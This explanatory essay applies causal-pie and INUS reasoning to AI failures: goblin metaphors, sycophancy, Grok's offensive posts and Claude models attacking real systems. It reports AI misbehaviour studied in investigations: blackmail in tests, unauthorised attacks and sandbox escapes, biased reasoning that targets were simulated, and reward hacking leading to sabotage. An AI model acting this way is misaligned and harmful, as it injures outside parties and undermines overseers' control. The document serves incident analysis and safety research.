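# Do AI model failures have root causes, or only contributing factors that combine?

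## How several causes can combine to make a model fail

When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually looks for the root cause, a single factor that explains the failure and can be fixed. Epidemiologists mostly think of each case of a disease as the result of several factors, none of which could have produced it alone. They call each of these factors a component cause. Engineers tend to say "contributing factor" and mean the same thing. The difference matters because a developer who has removed one of several factors may announce that the problem is gone when a different combination of factors could still cause it.

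A fairly harmless failure shows how developers use the phrase "root cause". Over several versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI wrote that a newer model, GPT-5.5, had started training "before we found the root cause of the goblins". The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which turned out to favour answers with creatures in them. In the same post, OpenAI more modestly described this signal as one of "many small incentives" that shape a model's behaviour.

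The reward signal can be the root cause only if the goblins would not have multiplied without it, which can be tested. But the goblins presumably needed other things too, including a great deal of human writing that mentions goblins. Calling the reward signal "the root cause" rather than "a cause" therefore also requires a reason to set it apart from them.

### Where a failure can enter

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, through the network and keeps adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line; "you're sort of growing it", as Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research put it in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

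Failures can come from the text a model is trained on. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that one of the company's older models, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in a test that gave it the opportunity. Anthropic traced this to pretraining. It believes the "original source" was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to a statement in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

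A pretrained network continues text but answers questions poorly. Developers therefore train it further on a smaller set of example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and the model picks up their style. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Developers often take fine-tuning examples from the output of earlier models, so a habit can pass from one generation to the next.

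In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used the Nerdy score as a reward at this stage, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the score tended to rate answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too flattering and too ready to agree. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

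A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its behaviour still depends on its input. Each conversation's input begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted replies with Nazi references on the social network X. xAI ran ablations, removing pieces to see what changed. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), it blamed three lines of instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

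The user's own message can also contribute, as can anything the product adds from the user's earlier conversations. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI reported that this memory feature sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison (2025) had already suspected the feature. Chance also plays a part. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure on one run and a good answer on the next. Even with the randomness setting at zero, small differences in hardware arithmetic can change the output, according to tianpan.co (2026), a personal engineering blog.

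Each of these stages contributes to a bad answer, if only by failing to correct an error from an earlier stage.

### What it takes to be a cause

The main definition of a cause used here goes back to a remark by David Hume in 1748: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Hume did not develop the idea further. According to Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, serious development began only in the 1970s, when philosophers, epidemiologists, lawyers and economists took it up at about the same time. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give a working version for medicine, in which a cause of a case of disease is an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which, other conditions being fixed, the disease would not have occurred when it did.

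When a model fails only some of the time, we can also define causes in terms of its failure rate, which is the share of runs, over a stated set of prompts and settings, in which the failure occurs. A factor is a cause of the failure if changing only that factor would have changed the rate.

This definition is broad enough to include the data centre's electricity supply. A cause need not be unusual, recent or anybody's fault, and it need not be enough to produce the outcome. Anyone who wants to call something a "root cause" has to add a further condition to the definition.

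### Rothman's causal pies

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a model of how causes of this kind combine. Rothman and Greenland introduce it with the example of a light switch. The light needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb as well as a flipped switch, even though the switch looks like the cause. Each of these four conditions is a component cause. Together they make up a sufficient cause, which is a set of conditions that inevitably produces the outcome and contains none that could be left out. Epidemiologists draw the set as a pie with one slice for each component. The other components that a given component needs to produce the outcome are its causal complement, so the complement of the switch is the power, the wiring and the bulb.

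Rothman and Greenland explain that people credit the switch for the light because it usually acts last, when everything else is already in place and nobody is thinking about it. When the bulb burns out and the switch no longer works, people notice that the light depended on the bulb too.

Most outcomes have more than one pie. A battery lantern would also light the room, and its pie contains no wall switch. A component that appears in every pie is a necessary cause. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of the tuberculosis bacterium. Nobody gets tuberculosis without it, but infection leads to active disease only together with other factors. Most known causes of disease are neither necessary nor sufficient. Removing one can still prevent many cases, specifically those in which its pie was the only complete one. If a second pie was also complete, the outcome still happens.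 This redundancy is the main reason a developer can remove a genuine cause and see no improvement.

A slice can be the absence of something, which matters especially for neural networks. One of the five pies in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* requires that a person has *not* had a certain exposure. Similarly, Anthropic said in its account of the blackmail that its later training at the time neither worsened nor improved the behaviour, so the absence of effective correction belongs in the pie next to the internet text.

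The slices also do not have to act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury leaves them with poor balance and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice together caused the fracture. Similarly, a text in a model's pretraining data can combine with a question a user typed this morning to cause a failure.

Most pies have slices that nobody can identify. Rothman and Greenland say that most, and sometimes all, of the components of biological effects are unknown, so diagrams usually include a slice marked U for "unknown". Neural networks are hardly more transparent than biological systems. Prevention still doesn't require knowing every slice, because removing any one of them makes that pie incomplete.

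We can roughly reconstruct the pies for the goblins from the published facts, though nobody at OpenAI drew them. One pie contains a habit learned from the reward, a user who had chosen the Nerdy personality (its system prompt called for "playful use of language"), a question with some room for metaphor, and U. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt, so there must be at least one more pie. GPT-5.5 also used the creature words more than its predecessor, although it launched without that personality. The Nerdy prompt was therefore a component cause but not a necessary one.

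It is harder to say whether the reward signal was necessary. OpenAI described a loop in which a model's rewarded outputs become fine-tuning data for later training. If the goblins in GPT-5.5's data came from that loop, the reward contributed to both pies. But OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly after launching GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, so the word must already have been in use before the rise. The reward may have had nothing to do with those earlier uses. The answer depends largely on whether "the failure" means any goblins or too many of them.

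### Mackie's version

The philosopher J. L. Mackie had arrived at nearly the same structure eleven years before Rothman. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. They cannot mean that the short-circuit was necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove would have done as well. Nor can they mean that it was sufficient, since without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot, nothing would have burned. What they mean, Mackie argues, is that it was an Insufficient but Necessary part of a condition that was itself Unnecessary but Sufficient. The initials give the name, INUS condition. As a formula, the fire happens if and only if

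(A and X) or Y

where A is the short-circuit, X is everything else it needed, and Y stands for all the other ways the house could have caught fire. In Rothman's vocabulary A is a component, X is its causal complement and Y is the other pies.

According to Mackie, someone who says that A caused a particular event usually implies that A has a place in a formula of this kind, that A and X were both present, and that no sufficient condition without A was complete at the time.

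This last implication is the most demanding for a developer, because it requires some knowledge of Y, the other routes to the failure that nobody has been investigating. Mackie illustrates the problem with a barn full of straw that is struck by lightning just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into it. Either would have been enough to start the fire, and people hesitate to call either one the cause. Removing the cigarette would not have saved the barn, and a developer who removes one sufficient cause of a model's failure will likewise still see the failure if another is present.

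The exception for conditions that contain A matters for the goblins. Mackie illustrates it with a cricketer who is injured and so does not bat, while his substitute drops a catch that he would have taken. The missed batting and the dropped catch were each enough to lose the match, so they are redundant with each other, but the injury led to both, and one can fairly say that it caused the defeat. If the Nerdy reward produced the goblins directly and also seeded the data for the next model, it plays the same role as the injury. Even if the reward best explains how the failure began, removing it does not clean data that already exist. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

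Passing all of Mackie's tests would not make the reward signal the root cause, because other factors can pass them too. If the inflammable material takes the place of A and the short-circuit moves into X, every condition still holds. Mackie's analysis separates causes from things that were merely present, but it gives no way to rank the causes within one pie.

### Why the pies cannot settle the question

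The pies represent every failure as a conjunction of factors, whatever the facts are, so the conjunctions by themselves prove very little about whether failures have root causes. Still, something like the argument that no failure has a root cause, because every failure is a conjunction, is common in writing about AI incidents. Tianpan.co objects that the usual method of investigation "looks for one root, not a conjunction", and holds that an AI incident typically has at least three interlocked causes, none of which would have triggered it alone. That may well be true of many incidents.

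To see this, take three factors, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off, and a model that either fails or does not. There are eight settings. Say that tests find failures in three of them: when A and B are on and C is off, when all three are on, and when B and C are on and A is off. Write each failing setting as a string of ANDs and join the strings with ORs:

(A and B and not C) or (A and B and C) or (not A and B and C)

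The first two strings differ only in C, so C makes no difference there and they shrink to "A and B". The last two differ only in A and shrink to "B and C". That leaves

(A and B) or (B and C)

which is two pies, with B in both. Nothing in the procedure depended on which settings failed. Any pattern of failures can go through the same steps, and so can any number of factors, since *n* factors have 2ⁿ settings and one can always list the bad ones. Factors that come in degrees, such as the weight of a reward, need a threshold first.

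One might object that real models are not so obliging, and that the same setting of the known factors sometimes fails and sometimes does not. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs*, proved that the result survives this. Take a single factor E and hold everything else about a run fixed, including the random draws. The run must then be one of four types. It fails with or without E, or only with E, or only without E, or not at all. Let A₀, A₁ and A₂ mark the first three types. Then a run fails if and only if

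A₀ or (A₁ and E) or (A₂ and not E)

The new variables stand for everything the investigator has not listed, including chance. A₁ is the unknown slice that must accompany E to complete a pie, and A₀ covers the pies that don't contain E. Two factors allow 16 types of run and three allow 256, but the construction is the same. Causes can be called "sufficient" even in a system that works by chance, because the random draw counts as one of the components.

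A failure that occurs whenever A is on and never otherwise has a single cause if any failure does. If we also list B, the procedure gives "(A and B) or (A and not B)", which simplifies to A. But if we include the fact that the servers had to be running, the formula becomes "A and servers running", which is a conjunction again. We can do this to any failure. If conjunctions ruled out root causes, we could therefore conclude, without examining any incidents, that no AI failure has a root cause.

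The formula also doesn't reliably describe the mechanism. VanderWeele and Robins imagine two poisons. One alone stops the heart, the other alone stops the breathing, and together they attack the nervous system. "Poison 1 or poison 2" predicts every death correctly, but there are three mechanisms, and even a complete record of who lived and who died would not reveal the third. Finding it requires knowledge of the body. For a language model, the equivalent would be knowledge of what happens inside the network.

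So the framework leaves open the possibility of root causes, and the remaining question is whether one component in its pies stands out from the others. This depends on the formula. In "(A and B) or (B and C)", B has some claim to be singled out, because removing B ends the failure and removing A or C alone does not. In "A and B", the two components play the same role, so any reason for preferring one has to come from outside the formula.

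### Three possible answers

Root cause analysis covers procedures that trace a failure back to something whose correction should keep it from recurring. The best-known of them, the "five whys", comes from Toyota. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer most associated with the company's production system, illustrated it with a machine that had stopped. An overload had blown a fuse because a bearing was running dry. The bearing was dry because the oil pump was drawing too little oil, which happened because the pump's shaft was worn. The shaft had worn because there was no strainer to keep out metal scrap. Replacing the fuse would have got the machine running only for a while, so the lasting repair was to add a strainer.

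The goblin case suits the method well. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins because its fine-tuning data did, the data mentioned them because earlier models had produced such outputs, and those models had produced them because a reward favoured them. At each step the questioner follows one cause and leaves out the other causes that combined with it, such as the failure to filter the data. Critics of the method object to this most. Whether it is a fault depends on whether there was one cause worth following, and people give three different answers to that question.

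Some say that certain failures have one root cause. Medicine's best example is smallpox, which *Causal models in epidemiology* describes as a well-defined disease with a single necessary virus, and as an exception among diseases. The other slices of its causal pie, such as being susceptible and meeting an infected person, were once so common that the presence of the virus determined whether people got the disease. Yet identifying the virus as the root cause did not determine the remedy, since vaccination works by removing susceptibility, a different slice. An AI failure of this kind would have one slice that belongs to every pie, and the other slices would be present nearly everywhere the model is used, so the failure would come and go with that one slice.

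Others say that no failure has a root cause. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update gives this view some support. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may have made the model sycophantic "when combined". If that is right, calling one of them, the thumbs-up reward, the root cause would be arbitrary. But one such case does not establish that no failure has a root cause, and neither does the fact that causes always act in combination. Defenders of this view need to show that in real failures the contributing causes are equally important, and that any cause that seems to stand out no longer does on closer inspection.

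On the remaining view, the label depends on what we want to do and what we take for granted. Pearce and Vandenbroucke discuss the textbook case, phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that can cause intellectual disability. It requires both certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, a substance found in ordinary food. Because almost everybody eats such a diet, having the genes practically amounts to having the disease, so doctors call it genetic, but they prevent the disability by changing the diet. Mackie calls what we take for granted the causal field, the range of cases within which we are looking for a difference. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer this year and not before, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, radiation cannot be the answer.

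The Grok incident fits this view well. In its apology, reprinted by Wccftech, xAI said the root cause was "an update to a code path upstream" of the bot, independent of the underlying language model. Its ablations pointed to three lines of instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that Musk had said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". These explanations can all be true. The update explains why Grok behaved this way on 8 July and not a week earlier, the three lines explain which part of the update caused the behavior, and Musk's remark addresses why some users could get such replies. But xAI's claim that the root cause was independent of the model does not explain why those lines had that effect on this particular model, when another might have stayed polite. Answering that would require looking at the model's training.

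## Stating the failure and testing the suspected causes

xAI's explanations of the Grok incident could all be true because they answered different questions. An investigation therefore has to begin by fixing the question. A usable one names the behaviour, the prompts and settings in which the model shows it, and something to compare it with.

Developers test how well a model can hack by giving it a practice target to break into. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models attacked real outside systems instead. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet open.

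### Which failure, and compared with what

The four incidents consist of seven runs. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Yet in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with similar features, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the worst incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. So whether the behaviour is extremely rare or the usual outcome depends on which prompts we count. Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates at face value, because the simulated exercise had no solution within its rules and an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

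In the same exercise, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs. Differences in training probably explain why Mythos 5 failed in 82% of runs rather than about 30%. To explain why any of the models failed at all, we need to look at what they had in common, including the impossible task. Which model needs explaining also depends on the behaviour we pick. Anthropic found that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a model works, in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

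A single transcript is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves, even when it is reassuring. In one incident, an internal research model broke into an outside system, came across the name of a real company, and stopped. Anthropic re-ran the model from that point many times, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the runs. The original transcript made the model look more cautious than it usually was.

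Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a separate test of Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, so a drop to 12% after a fix would be very weak evidence that the fix worked.

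Sorting the suspected causes by when they act also helps. Some are present when the model is used, such as a line in the prompt, and an investigator can change them without retraining the model. Others acted during training, and only their effect on the weights remains. Editing prompts may show that a model attacks whenever the prompt contains a certain line. But the model's sensitivity to that line came from training, so further prompt edits will not explain it.

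### Removal tests and insertion tests

An investigator can test a suspected cause in two ways. A removal test takes the factor out of a system that fails, to see whether the failure stops. An insertion test puts the factor into a system that works, to see whether the failure appears. The two tests often lead to opposite conclusions about whether the factor is a cause.

Suppose we suspect both a habit the model picked up in training and a line in its system prompt. Each can be present or absent, so there are four combinations. The table gives the outcome for each combination if the failure needs both factors (AND) and if either one is enough (OR).

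| Habit from training | Line in prompt | Does it fail under AND? | Does it fail under OR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | no |
| present | absent | no | yes |
| absent | present | no | yes |
| present | present | yes | yes |

A removal test starts in the bottom row and takes one factor away, while an insertion test starts in the top row and adds one. Under AND, removing either factor stops the failure, so removal tests identify both as causes. Inserting either one alone doesn't produce the failure, so an investigator who relied on insertion tests would wrongly rule out both.

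Under OR, either factor alone produces the failure, so insertion tests identify both. Removing one factor changes nothing because the other still produces the failure, so an investigator who relied on removal tests would conclude that neither factor matters.

A negative result from one kind of test therefore cannot rule a factor out. It is also easy to read too much into a positive result. A developer who deletes the prompt line and sees the failure stop has shown that this system needed the line to fail, but it may have needed the habit just as much. To find out, the developer has to fill in all four cells. Real cells contain failure rates rather than a plain yes or no, so the developer must then calculate how far the factors depend on each other.

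Reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task as intended, seems to provide an example of AND. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to hack its rewards also began sabotaging research and cooperating with bad actors. Preventing the hacking stopped this wider misbehaviour, as did presenting the hacking as acceptable during training, even though the model still learned to hack. The wider misbehaviour apparently needed both the hacking and a context in which hacking counted as wrong.

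*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a negative insertion test, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning alone showed no broad misalignment. One possible reason is that the model lacked the hints about how to hack that Anthropic had given its own model. But the rate of successful hacking stayed very low throughout, so the experimenters may have barely inserted the suspected factor, reward hacking. Experimenters should check that the factor was actually inserted before drawing conclusions from a negative result.

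### Backup causes

The OR column covers two situations, which *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes by timing. In overdetermination, two sufficient causes are complete at the same moment. In preemption, one is complete first and produces the outcome, which the other would otherwise have produced later.

Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, discusses two rocks that shatter a window together, a case much like Mackie's barn. The window would still break if we removed only one throw, so removal tests would identify neither throw as a cause. Schaffer argues that both are. Fischer's *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* describes how an investigator can detect such causes. When there is a backup, changing one cause does not prevent the effect, and the dependence shows up only if we also counteract the backup. In terms of the table, this means removing the prompt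 line first and then testing the habit.

Such coincidences are more common than they sound, especially when the pies share components. Suppose everyone in a group has had a certain exposure, which causes the disease when combined with one other component, and a second pie consists of two different components. If each of these three components is present in 40% of people, independently of the others, both pies are complete in 6.4% of the group. If the second pie instead combines the exposure's partner with one new component, which is also present in 40% of people, the share rises to 16%. A model's bad behaviors often come from the same data or the same reward, so we should expect their pies to share components too.

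Redundancy also occurs inside a network. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of earlier ones. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off individual attention layers, which carry information between words, and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. This "Hydra effect", as they called it, appeared even though nobody had trained the model to cope with missing parts. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda found similar self-repair in several families of models, though it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

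So if an investigator disables a part of the network and the failure continues, that part may still have been producing the failure until then. The investigator can apply Fischer's remedy literally by recording what the later layers did in the original run, holding them to those values, and then disabling the suspected part. This is much easier in a network than in a body, but the answer is somewhat artificial because the later layers would normally have compensated.

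### Causes as minimal sets of settings

*Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) defines these tests formally for the chain of programs that loads data, trains a model and scores it. A combination of settings is a hypothetical root cause if it occurs in at least one failed run and no successful one. It is a definitive root cause if every run with that combination fails, whatever values the other settings take from among those already tried. A definitive root cause is minimal if no smaller part of the combination is itself definitive.

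Their worked example begins with three runs. The only failure combined a training method called gradient boosting with version 2.0 of a software library. Both successes used other methods and version 1.0, so the runs did not show whether the method or the library version caused the failure. The debugging program first tested gradient boosting on another dataset. It failed again with version 2.0 but scored 0.7 with version 1.0, above the pass mark of 0.6, which ruled out the method as the cause. The program then ran the other two methods with version 2.0. They scored 0.3 and 0.1, which confirmed that the library version was the cause. Similarly, when developers change several things between model releases, they cannot tell from the releases alone which change caused a new failure.

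*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. A sufficient explanation of a crash is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces it on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full track prevents it. In the paper's example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 still cause it. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, though those two alone would not cause it.

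This extends insertion and removal tests from single factors to sets, and shows why testing one factor at a time isn't enough. A companion paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), gives each factor a degree of responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest set of factors that includes it and alters the outcome when changed. Obstacle 3 gets 1/2 because the investigator has to change one other obstacle as well. The paper then refines the score to account for how far the obstacles would have to move.

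The definitions depend heavily on how one states the failure. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues define "the same failure" as a crash at the same obstacle, so a car that misses obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 2 instead has avoided the original failure. They also assume that nothing varies except the obstacles, and the equivalent assumption is false for most language models. Searching through sets of obstacles also takes many runs. Nineteen obstacles have more than 500,000 subsets, and in the hardest setting an orderly search needed 3,169 simulation runs, compared with 2,305 for the method that the paper proposes. That many runs is feasible in a driving simulator, but impractical if each one requires retraining a large language model.

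*Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2024) defines a root cause very differently, as any intervention on the system, or set of interventions, that raises its failure rate. By this definition a single slice of a causal pie can be a root cause, whereas for Lourenço and colleagues a root cause is an entire pie. Most people instead use the phrase to mean one slice that matters more than the others. When a developer announces a root cause that an automated tool has found, it helps to ask which definition the tool used.

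Weilbach and colleagues also rank suspected causes by changing one at a time, which keeps the computation manageable. They justify this by arguing that several root causes are very unlikely to occur at exactly the same moment. That may be reasonable for an assembly line, but a trained model's habits are all permanently present in its weights, so the assumption wrongly excludes the cases in the table's OR column.

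### What the tests cost and how far to trust them

Editing the prompt of a finished model is the easiest test. It takes minutes, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. However, it can only detect causes that are present when the model is used, and small differences in wording can change the result. When Anthropic interrupted its transcripts to question the models, they often answered a general question like "What's going on?" differently from a pointed one about the internet.

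The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so starting over for every test would have been slow. Resampling avoids this. The investigator cuts the transcript at a point of interest, changes one thing, and lets the model continue many times to get a failure rate for each version. But everything before the cut stays in place, so a model may keep misbehaving partly because the transcript already shows it misbehaving. Anthropic also used other models to grade the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions alike.

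Investigators can rerun an AI model with a single factor changed, whereas epidemiologists cannot observe the same patient over the same year both with and without smoking. A model's random choices come from a number generator, so investigators can repeat a run by fixing the generator's starting point, the seed, and keeping the hardware and software the same. Weilbach and colleagues do something similar for physical systems. They work out which random disturbances occurred in one failed run, hold them fixed, replace the behaviour of one part at one moment with its normal behaviour, and check whether the failure goes away.

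Using the same random numbers for both runs helps less when the texts are long. Once the change leads to one different word, those numbers apply to different choices, and the runs diverge for reasons that have little to do with the factor being tested. A matched pair of runs can still be informative about the next step, but for later steps, running each version many times and comparing rates is safer.

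Researchers can also edit activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes a text. This is the most direct test of a suspected mechanism, but it requires knowing which numbers to change, and later layers may compensate for the change. Reading activations without editing them doesn't test a cause, because even a perfect reading wouldn't show whether the signal influenced what the model did. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output can be made up.

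The only direct test of a training-time cause is to train again without it. This is by far the most expensive option, and it adds noise, since the same recipe yields a somewhat different model each time. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with environments designed to teach the model to respect boundaries and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the "run-to-run variance" that Anthropic had seen before. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now considers leaving the environments out a mistake. The comparison was also a poor removal test because the released version had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

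### What resampling found in the Anthropic incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. If so, making the environment look more real should have stopped them.

Anthropic tried this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan. Cues that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of runs regardless. Similarly, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the AISI incident in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

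The belief may still have played a part. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model dropped its planned route in every run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. Apparently the model had to be certain that the host was real, rather than just unsure, before it would stop in most runs. A factor that matters only beyond some threshold will look irrelevant in any test that stays below it, so investigators should remove a factor completely before ruling it out.

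In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Before any changes, it took some action against the target in about 69% of resampled runs. Adding a record that showed a long-established business left the rate at about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to 0%. Both models attacked a real system without permission, but the evidence that stopped one had little to do with what stopped the other. "Unauthorised attack" is therefore probably too broad a category to have one explanation.

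The model's own activity was also a contributing factor. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when the reminder came last in the transcript, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the preceding transcript. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but something in the accumulated transcript prevented it from doing so.

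Anthropic inserted a sentence at the start of the internal research model's reasoning. The model backed off in every run when the sentence stated that the environment was real, and in none when it stated that the environment was a simulation. A neutral sentence, used as a control, raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so some of the effect of such an edit can come from the interruption itself. In a separate test, Anthropic offered the model a way to end the task without penalty if the environment had broken down. The model took it in every run, within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had disappeared. The lack of an exit was therefore a contributing factor, separate from the model's beliefs about the internet.

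### Eighty defective training environments

None of this explains why training produced models that behaved this way. Anthropic mainly suspected reward hacking, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an insertion test. A training environment consists of a task and a way to score the model's attempts. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had cheated on during training or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulated exercises, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. Before that training, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack (Qi, Wright and colleagues, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). Anthropic later simulated a real attack in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The deliberately misaligned model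 carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and eight ordinary Claude models never did.

This is a strong result for an insertion test, because the effect is large and the baseline is zero. It shows that defective environments can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in the real incidents. The experiment used only defective environments, whereas in the spring Anthropic had flagged just over 10% of the environments in its production mix, and it put those back only after repairs. The comparison with the starting model is also slightly flawed, because that model had undergone less reinforcement learning of every kind. A model trained for equally long on sound environments would be a better control, and Anthropic's ordinary models only partly serve as one.

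A model that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave may also fail differently from the model it stands in for. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares such models with the animals that biologists study in place of humans, and notes that researchers who want to learn about future AI systems have no target to check them against. Here the target, Mythos 5, exists, and the match is imperfect. Qi and colleagues report that their model attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. When Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulated exercise, its reasoning always treated either the infrastructure or the people as fake. The insertion test may therefore have produced a related failure rather than the one that needed explaining.

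Qi and colleagues call reward hacking only a "plausible risk factor". Anthropic likewise does not consider cheating in training the sole cause. It says the test set-up also contributed, because telling the models they had no internet access may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

### Why harm was possible, and why the model reasoned that way

The configuration error made harm possible. Anthropic calls it the "proximate cause" and believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The removal test gives the same answer, since a model without a connection cannot attack anyone over the internet. But misconfiguration is not a necessary component of the pie, because in the AISI incident the connection was intentional and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions. The component that both cases share is internet access,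 whether accidental or intentional.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the test environment's security and the model's alignment as separate questions. It says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It refers to the incident's "contributing causes" in the plural, and it investigates alignment failures as an additional dimension of the incident, alongside AISI's security work.

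Anthropic "could not identify a single root cause" for Mythos 5's convenient interpretation of the evidence, which it calls biased reasoning. It first checked whether reinforcement learning had rewarded this reasoning. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training, whereas one would expect an increase if training had encouraged them. Much more rarely, in about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated, though it did this more than most other recent models. Anthropic also points out that many of its training environments really are simulations. A model may therefore have learned to assume a simulation whenever it is uncertain, from environments with nothing wrong with them.

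The most informative test resumed training from a checkpoint midway through the original run, with a larger set of environments that teach appropriate boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias, the average was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the additional environments. The lack of such training was therefore probably a contributing factor. However, the test compared only two trained models, and some of the difference could be the usual noise between training runs.

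Biased reasoning cannot be the whole explanation either. Claude Opus 4.6 and several other older models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the scale that measures it. Yet Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions in only 21% of runs of the simulated exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Either biased reasoning leads to harm only in combination with something Mythos 5 had more of, such as recklessness or persistence, or the scale misses the kind of bias that mattered.

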